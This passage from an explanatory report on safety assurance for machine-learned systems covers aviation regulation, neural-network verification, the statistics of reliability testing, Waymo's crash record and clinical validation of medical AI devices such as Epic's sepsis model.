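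EASA accepts explanations that suit the user and the risk, with extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain the model. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view and told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, however well they performed.

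Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Another proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third edition of its concept paper. According to EASA (2026), this edition adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports a proposal to let some systems with a proven overall safety benefit qualify for an assurance level one step lower. If EASA adopts this, it will need good evidence of the benefit, and that evidence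 is hardest to get before a system enters service.

The FAA has preferred to start with individual projects. Its approach, set out in the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, is to use existing aviation rules wherever they work, begin with low-risk uses and treat frozen models separately from those that keep learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, describe an early case. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot could ignore. The function was level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network's domain, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules.

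The network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power. Its developers could still use that algorithm to calculate the expected answer for as many test flights as they liked. The truck's developers have no such algorithm for recognising people, so they need a person to label every test picture. The Collins case shows that the FAA's process can accommodate a neural network, but the truck's detector poses a much harder problem.

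According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also has doubts about ED-324 because it thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The objection is reasonable, because there is little evidence that following a prescribed process makes software safe. But some faults, such as an overlap between training and test data, can be found only by examining the process.

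### What mathematicians proved about ACAS Xu

Testing can cover only some of a network's possible inputs. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for all of them, or to find an input for which it fails.

The toy networks are small enough to verify by hand, without test pictures. One property to check is "if h is at least 0.8, the network reports a person, whatever the value of y". In the height network, b is then at least 4 × 0.8 − 1 = 2.2. Since a is never negative, the score is at least 1.2, and the property holds for every possible input. In the yellow network, a is zero whenever y is at most 0.25. The score is then at most −0.5, so the property fails, and the visitor in the dark coat is a counterexample.

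ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated a very large table that gives the best advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict", for each situation. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance and direction and how both aircraft are moving.

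In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for verifying networks of this kind. Each neuron calculates max(0, x), where x is a linear function of its inputs, so its output is either zero or x. If we fix which case applies to each neuron, the whole network reduces to linear equations, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. To avoid checking them all, Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to.

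One property was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for every network the property applied to. Of the ten such properties, Reluplex found counterexamples to two in at least one network and ran out of time on another, although *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) credits it with proving all ten. The counterexamples were arguably as useful as the proofs, because they gave engineers exact situations to investigate.

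These proofs cover only the networks, not the whole collision-avoidance system. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can give the proven response to a situation that doesn't exist.

This work is difficult to extend to the truck's camera, partly because nobody knows how to state what should be proved. "Straight ahead and approaching" is easy to write as limits on ACAS Xu's inputs, because these are angles and speeds, but nobody has a formula that describes a kneeling person in terms of pixel values. The proofs would also need more computing power, because a one-megapixel colour camera supplies about three million numbers per picture instead of five, and the networks that process them are far larger.

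For some image networks, researchers can prove the narrower property that no small change to the pixels of a given picture will alter the answer. This rules out some of the bizarre errors described earlier, but a proof about a picture of one standing worker covers only pictures that are almost identical to it. It would not cover a picture of the same worker kneeling a second later, because thousands of pixels would have changed by large amounts.

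### An argument for a level A runway system

Developers of software at the highest levels can't use ED-324 or, so far, EASA's guidance. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for GE Aerospace, tried to construct an argument for a level A network in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA published the study in July 2026, with a notice that it isn't agency policy.

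They use *Overarching Properties*, a possible alternative to detailed standards such as DO-178C that NASA and the FAA are considering. A developer argues that the product has three properties:

- *Intent*: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete.
- *Correctness*: the product does what that description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

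The system is hypothetical. After an aircraft lands, cameras on its nose and wings photograph the runway. Each camera feeds its own network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight computer combines the three estimates and steers. Failure could be catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assume level A.

Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for a network, because nobody can divide a network into required and unrequired parts. Paul and colleagues therefore list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and require the developer to deal with each one, either through requirements on the network or in the equipment that receives its output. For example, they require the flight computer to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

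The study improves on approaches that equate a network's accuracy with its safety. It traces a wrong estimate from one network through to the aircraft's steering, and concludes that a network can cause a dangerous failure even when it works as well as anyone could expect. It also states clearly what someone would have to prove.

It doesn't prove those things. The listed failures are examples, and Paul and colleagues accept that it is hard to show such a list is complete. The sample requirements call for the network to calculate the aircraft's angle but don't specify how accurately, and they omit the aircraft's distance from the centre line. An argument for Intent would fail on these requirements alone, though the study presents them only as illustrations.

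The example network is also very different from one that would be used in practice. Researchers had trained it on about 179,000 pictures of a single runway in a flight simulator, all taken by a camera on the right wing. They had shrunk each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that they could analyse the network with a verification tool. At that size a runway's painted line is still recognisable, but a person in a warehouse aisle would be a few grey squares. The network's average squared error was four to six times as high on night pictures as in the other conditions.

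The three cameras protect against this less than they appear to. If all three subsystems use the same trained network, darkness could cause the same error in all of them, and the disagreement alarm would not sound. It would also not sound if two of them gave the same wrong answer. The FAA's rule on single failures would require an applicant to show that the three fail independently, and the study contains no evidence that they do. Paul and colleagues describe the three-camera arrangement as a simple example and say that other solutions are possible.

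Daw and Holloway, who have worked on Overarching Properties for the FAA, reject the criticism that the properties are too abstract to be practical. The runway study partly supports them, because the properties did lead to specific requirements. But it leaves questions unanswered, including how to test whether data are representative, recognise an unfamiliar input, detect a model's failures during operation, and assign a model a failure probability, as engineers do for an ordinary sensor.

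## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Engineers can estimate an ordinary sensor's failure rate by running many copies and counting how many break. Counting failures also works for a trained model, because its wrong outputs occur with some frequency in real use, even though each has a systematic cause. But safety standards require failure rates so low that confirming them by counting can take centuries.

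### The failure-free test

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it has to act, and that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't change the odds of another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want n to be large enough that a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

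For small p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a system that runs continuously, p is the failure rate per hour and 3/p is the number of failure-free hours needed.

The 95 percent confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95 percent probability that this particular system meets the limit.

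| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in a billion hours, the aircraft limit for catastrophic conditions | 3 billion hours | 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for about 340 years |
| Fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the truck's SIL 2 limit | 3 million hours | 100 trucks running 4,000 hours a year for seven and a half years |
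| The truck's detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand | 3,000 encounters | One truck meeting ten people an hour for 300 hours |

The truck's maker could finish the 3,000 encounters in about a month, but they would be far too few to show that the truck meets SIL 2. At ten encounters an hour, SIL 2 allows at most one miss in ten million encounters.

Each failure during the test increases the number of trials needed, to about 4.7/p with one failure and about 6.3/p with two. The truck's safety case reports two misses in 2,000 recorded approaches, a measured rate of one in a thousand. At 95 percent confidence, that only supports a claim of fewer than about one in 320. To claim fewer than one in a thousand, the developers would need about 6,300 approaches with only two misses. If they retrain the model to eliminate those misses, they have to restart the count from zero because the earlier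 results came from a different model.

### Why video frames don't count as trials

The truck's camera takes ten pictures a second, so a developer who counted each picture as a trial could collect 3,000 trials in five minutes. Most of the pictures would show the same few workers in almost the same positions, so a detector that missed a worker in one picture would tend to miss that worker in the next.

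Pai (2025) works through a similar case in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for no-entry signs, and the system reports a sign if the model detects it in at least six of twelve pictures. The system must not fail to report a sign more than twice in 10,000 taxi operations. Suppose the model misses the sign in one picture out of ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of seven or more misses in twelve pictures would be about one in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. If the model instead misses a given sign either in all twelve pictures or in none, its accuracy per picture is the same, but the system fails one time in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

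Pai accepts that the pictures are not independent and uses the calculation only to set a target for the model. Developers have to test the system on real sequences of pictures to verify that it meets its limit.

For the truck, a sensible trial is one whole encounter with a person, though encounters are not fully independent if the same ten people work every shift. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make a reliability assessment "extremely optimistic", and derives more cautious limits that account for an assessor's doubts about independence.

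### The limits of testing

Two papers published in 1993 showed how hard it is to establish very high reliability by testing, even for conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

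NASA's Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to plot how reliability improves as developers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the developers would believe the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it is. A truck maker that adds a second detector could also wrongly assume that failures are independent.

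Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record tells an observer who knows nothing else about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of running without failure give only an even chance of another thousand without failure. In data on large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

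Littlewood and Strigini argue that one failure in a billion hours is a reasonable requirement, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), explains that the limit to what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Others have credited them with a fixed limit, but they did not propose one.

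According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20 percent, the same cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

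Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles would be enough to test a claim about them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before release to demonstrate safety with respect to deaths.

These calculations assume that the car, its software and the roads all stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on the System Safety mailing list, concedes that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculations as a check on overconfidence. A company isn't justified in making a claim that its mileage can't support even under these ideal assumptions.

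### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors know something about a car before it goes on the road, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They start with a *prior*, a description of how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and update it with the results. But a few failure-free miles change the prior very little, so the conclusion depends heavily on it, and assessors may have chosen its shape for mathematical convenience.

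*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a single statement, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below ε". Many different priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If the test produces no failures, the worst prior puts 90 percent of the probability exactly at ε and the other 10 percent just above p, the limit the developer wants to claim. The odds that the system meets the limit are then roughly

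odds after n miles = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

Suppose the developer wants to match the human fatality rate and is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95 percent. That takes 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If the prior confidence is only 10 percent, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. (The comparison with 275 million is loose, since Bayesian confidence is a probability that the claim is true, while Kalra and Paddock's figure describes how demanding the test is.)

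The same reasoning could cut the truck's 3,000 encounters to about 750 if its engineers had good grounds for 90 percent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such grounds could come from a simple back-up system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, and from how similar systems performed after passing similar checks. A certified laser scanner provides such evidence for the truck as a whole, but there is very little for the camera's detector alone.

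A developer's good track record also justifies only limited confidence in its next product. If its last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known about it, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare are often wrong. An assessor offered 90 percent prior confidence should ask how often similar confidence has been justified.

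The method guards against overconfidence in two ways. It never supports a claim better than ε, however many miles the car drives, because the assessor had no evidence for anything better. Failures also sharply increase the mileage it requires. After 43 deaths, a developer trying to show a fatality rate 20 percent below the human one would need about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis.

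### Scenario testing and ISO 21448

Ordinary driving is an inefficient test because most of it is easy. *Scenario testing* concentrates on difficult situations and then allows for how often they occur. If mᵢ is the detector's miss rate in situation i, and fᵢ is the share of encounters that involve it, then

overall miss rate = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + f₃m₃ + …

Suppose one encounter in a thousand involves a kneeling worker. In normal operation, the truck would have to encounter three million people to encounter 3,000 who are kneeling. The developers can instead stage 3,000 encounters with kneeling people or dummies. If the detector misses none of them, they can claim a miss rate below one in a thousand for kneeling workers. Kneeling workers would then account for less than one miss per million encounters overall.

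This saves a lot of testing, but the sum is complete only if it includes every situation, even those nobody thought of, such as a worker carrying a mirror.

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on performance limits, divides situations according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are supposed to look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual posture, that turn a limitation of the system into a hazard. They test the known hazardous situations directly and change the design, or restrict where the vehicle may drive, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

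ISO 21448 calls for developers to search for unknown hazardous situations, for example through long road trials, randomly varied tests and the study of accidents and field data. Situations found this way are then treated as known. Developers also set a validation target, such as a number of hours without a certain kind of event, and argue that meeting it makes the risk from undiscovered situations low enough. The standard leaves them to choose and justify the target, and the 3/p rule applies to it too.

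The Good–Turing method gives a rough estimate of how often new situations will arise. Suppose reviewers sort 3,000 logged encounters by situation and find six situations that occurred exactly once. Dividing six by 3,000 gives an estimate that about one future encounter in 500 will involve a situation that isn't in the log. At ten encounters an hour, the truck would meet a new situation about every 50 hours. Most would be harmless, but the truck's limit is one miss in ten million encounters, so a very small share of dangerous ones could be enough to exceed it. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the encounters, and it doesn't apply to a different warehouse.

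### When simulated tests count

A simulator can run dangerous scenarios without hurting anyone, and far faster than real time. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020 and driven about 20 million real miles. If simulated miles counted the same as real ones, Waymo would have completed more than 36 times the 275 million miles required by Kalra and Paddock's test.

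Simulated results can support a failure rate only if several conditions hold. The model must make the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones, which is a stricter condition than the images looking realistic to a person. Simulated people must move and react as real people do. The mix of situations must match real use, or the developers must know how often each situation occurs in real use and correct for the difference. The software tested in the simulator must be the version that will go into the vehicle.

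Developers can check some of this by repeating a sample of physical tests in the simulator and comparing the results one by one, because the averages can match even when the individual results differ. For example, if the real detector misses kneeling workers and the simulated one misses tall workers equally often, the overall miss rates will match, but the simulator won't reliably predict what will happen in the warehouse.

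Littlewood and Strigini point out in a 2011 article that when simulated tests are easy to run in large numbers, the remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the *oracle*, the program or person that decides whether each result was correct. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator has an error that hides failures, no number of perfect simulated runs can raise confidence above 99 percent. Developers can reduce that doubt only by comparing the simulator with the real world.

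### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its crash data and compares them with data on human drivers in the same areas.

To compare itself fairly with human drivers, Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, because it has to report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while people often report nothing. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

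| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo adjusted the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This is the most disputable adjustment, but without it Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate.

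The figures for serious injury or death imply about three Waymo crashes, while the benchmark predicts about 58. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three is roughly 0.6 to 9, and even nine would be far below 58. A few serious crashes may be missing from the count, since Waymo classifies a case as unknown when it can't obtain the police report in time.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 percent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent below it.

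Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, Waymo could have no deaths over that distance and still fall just short of 95 percent confidence that it matches them. One death in a crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it, would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

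Waymo also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, as evidence on deaths. In simulation, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and they can't include new kinds of fatal crash that a computer might cause.

Independent researchers also found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Waymo's own data show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in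 Austin. The two results cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right.

According to Quartz (2026), other analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles, and the cities involved get little snow. The comparison combines many versions of the software, so it describes their average performance, which is not necessarily that of the version now on the road.

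The choice of benchmark also matters. Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This comparison is right for judging whether the service has made local streets safer, and the evidence that it has reduced injuries is strong. But that evidence doesn't show that the cars meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

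### Evidence that arrives after release

Waymo collected these miles by driving among the public, so they could not have justified the decision to start. The company itself calls the data retrospective and says it relies on its safety case, which it completes before releasing each version, to support the claim that the cars are safe enough.

The usual reply to this objection is *staged deployment*. A company starts with a few vehicles in an easy area, perhaps with a safety driver, and expands as evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that can adapt in this way. Littlewood and Strigini suggest in a 2011 article setting looser requirements early in a system's life, and openly treating the decision as a political one about acceptable risk.

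Their 1993 formula shows roughly how fast a company can expand. A company that relies only on its failure-free record and doubles its total mileage at each stage has an even chance of its first failure in the next stage. For a 90 percent chance of no failure, the next stage can add only a ninth of the mileage driven so far. Few businesses would accept such slow growth, so in practice they depend on the evidence they had before the first stage.

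Evidence from one stage also carries over only partly to the next. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then moves to a new city or receives new software. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the car will be at least as safe as before, the car needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent confident, the car needs another 170 million, more than twice the original test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise concludes that every software version needs some road testing of its own.

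Staged deployment works reasonably well for injuries, which are common enough for a small fleet to reveal a problem. It is much less useful for rare disasters, because the early stages will probably pass without one even if the system is unsafe. It also exposes pedestrians near the first hundred cars to a test they have not agreed to take part in.

It would be safer for the truck's maker to let a certified laser scanner control the emergency stop while the camera's detector runs alongside it without controlling anything. The detector's misses would then hurt nobody, and a hundred trucks would record about four million encounters a year. If the detector missed nobody, four weeks would be enough to claim a miss rate below one in 100,000, but a SIL 2 claim would still take seven and a half years without changing the model. Someone would also have to review the video, because the scanner detects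 pallets as readily as people, and a person whom both devices missed would not appear in the log.

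## Clinical evidence for medical AI

Manufacturers of medical AI devices need evidence that a device helps patients as well as evidence that it is safe. A device can make correct predictions and still not help patients, because a warning is useful only if a doctor acts on it in time and has a treatment to offer. By contrast, a truck that stops for every person in its path has fulfilled its safety function.

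### Safe design and clinical benefit

Two international standards cover most of the engineering. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists the device's hazards, estimates the risk from each and reduces it, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protection such as an alarm, and only as a last resort by printing a warning. The manufacturer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale. ISO 14971 gives no figure for acceptable risk, so manufacturers write their own criteria, as providers do under the EU AI Act. IEC 62304 covers the software, which it sorts into safety classes A to C.

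Clinical evaluation is meant to find out whether patients benefit, which neither standard covers. It can draw on studies that provide evidence of very different strength. In a *retrospective* study, developers run the model on stored records with known diagnoses. In a *prospective* study, they follow new patients as they arrive, so the model also has to handle late or missing test results. In a *randomised trial*, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the device, so a large difference in outcomes between the two groups is probably due to the device.

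In June 2026, ISO (2026) published TS 24971-2, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, it covers risks from training data, bias, poor explainability, continuous learning and *model drift*, a loss of accuracy as conditions change. Using this list, a manufacturer might realise that a hospital's new scanner could make a cancer detector less accurate. But NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the guide adds no process or requirements to ISO 14971. The manufacturer still decides how much lost accuracy is acceptable. The guide also excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

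### Three routes to the American market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. A manufacturer has three main ways to seek its permission to sell an AI device.

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on sale | The new device is *substantially equivalent* to the older one |
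| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | High-risk, such as many implants | The device is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical trials |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people. This route compares a new device with an older one, called the *predicate*. Under FDA guidance on infusion pumps, if the new device has the same intended use as the predicate but different technology, the manufacturer's data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

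Suppose a company has trained a model to mark brain scans that may show bleeding, so that a radiologist reads those first. The company names a predicate, which is a program already on the market with the same purpose. It then tests the model on 400 stored scans, half of which show a bleed. The model detects 92 percent of the bleeds, compared with a published figure of 91 percent for the predicate. The FDA could clear the model on this kind of evidence, even though nobody had measured whether patients get treated sooner or whether radiologists take less care over unmarked scans. The predicate may have reached the market on a similar test, and the next company can name this model as its own predicate.

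Accuracy could also decline along such a chain. With 200 bleeds in the test, the 95 percent confidence interval around 92 percent runs from about 87 to 95 percent, so the model could really be a few points worse than its predicate. Losses too small for any one test to detect might add up over several generations of devices.

The 510(k) route is sensible for a device that differs from a well-tested predicate only in its casing or battery, since repeating a trial would take years and doctors would learn nothing from it. The route is harder to defend for a newly trained model, because two models with the same purpose and average accuracy can miss quite different patients, just as the yellow and height networks missed different people in the warehouse.

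In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft covers the whole life of a device and includes a sample *model card*, a short summary of what a model is for and how it performed. In early 2026 the final version was on the FDA's B-list, which is for guidance the agency will publish if it has the resources. Even a final version would contain recommendations and not binding rules. The agency has finished separate guidance on model changes that it authorises in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

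### From accuracy to missed cases and false alarms

Developers usually report a model's *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. To work out how often the model's positive and negative results will be right on a ward, a hospital also needs the *prevalence*, the share of patients there who have the illness.

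Epic Systems, which supplies many American hospitals with patient records software, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, the study used the threshold at which the model detected 60 percent of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, where 4.1 percent of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis, specificity at that threshold was 83 percent.

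Out of 10,000 such patients, 410 develop sepsis. The model warns staff about 60 percent of them, or 246, and misses 164. It also raises false alarms for 17 percent of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, or 1,630.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 246 | 164 missed | 410 |
| No sepsis | 1,630 false alarms | 7,960 | 9,590 |
| Total | 1,876 | 8,124 | 10,000 |

Only 246 of the 1,876 patients with an alert have sepsis, or 13 percent. This share is the *positive predictive value*:

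sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on prevalence. In a hospital where only 1 percent of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 60 correct alerts and 1,683 false ones, so about one alert in 29 would be correct.

The 60 percent figure also excludes many patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. With them included, the model gave a usable warning in about 42 percent of cases.

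The table counts each patient once, but the model rescores patients repeatedly, so the table leaves out most of the alerts staff could receive. If every score above the threshold set off an alert, Michigan's staff would have to check 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports about 24 false alerts per correct one when every alert is counted, and describes such levels as probably unsustainable. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first.

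### The Epic sepsis model's first version

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had not taken the model through any of the FDA's three review routes. A 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's *area under the curve* was 0.63, meaning it had a 63 percent chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

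*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, at the usual threshold, the model's first version had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent. In 10,000 stays, that means it would correctly identify 231 patients with sepsis, miss 469 and raise about 1,700 false alarms.

Epic had reported much better results, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes, which one of the 2021 researchers called imprecise in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's use of antibiotic orders to make predictions may also explain the difference. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from an alert at that point.

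The second version performed better, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. But the threshold needed to detect 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each health system had adjusted the model to its own records. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. As of August 2025, more than a hundred organisations were still using the first version.

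These studies are *external validations*, in which people other than the developer test a model on their own patients. They can show that a model is inaccurate, as the 2021 study did, but not whether its alerts save lives. For the patients it identified correctly, the second version's alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors ordered the first relevant test or drug. A few hours can matter greatly in sepsis, but Wong and colleagues had no comparable patients whose doctors received no alerts. Their method would also have counted an alert as a false alarm if it prompted early treatment and the patient never developed sepsis.

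### What developers tested before clearance

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the evidence available when the FDA authorised each device on its AI list. Developers had reported clinical studies for about half of the devices and stated that they had done none for a quarter. Most of the studies were retrospective, and only 2 percent were randomised trials.

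Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. The main measure in 28 of the trials was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Only three mainly measured something patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to live independently. Nine of the trials had fewer than a hundred participants.

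Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials mainly through links in the FDA's own device summaries, so they could have missed trials that hospitals or universities ran independently. The true number tested on patient outcomes is therefore probably higher than three, though it would take a great many missed trials to change the overall picture. Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite the Epic model's failure as a warning about devices with too little evidence. That is a fair warning to hospitals, but the failure is weak evidence about the 510(k) route because the model's first version never went through it.

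Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records to see whether devices with less clinical evidence were recalled more often. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

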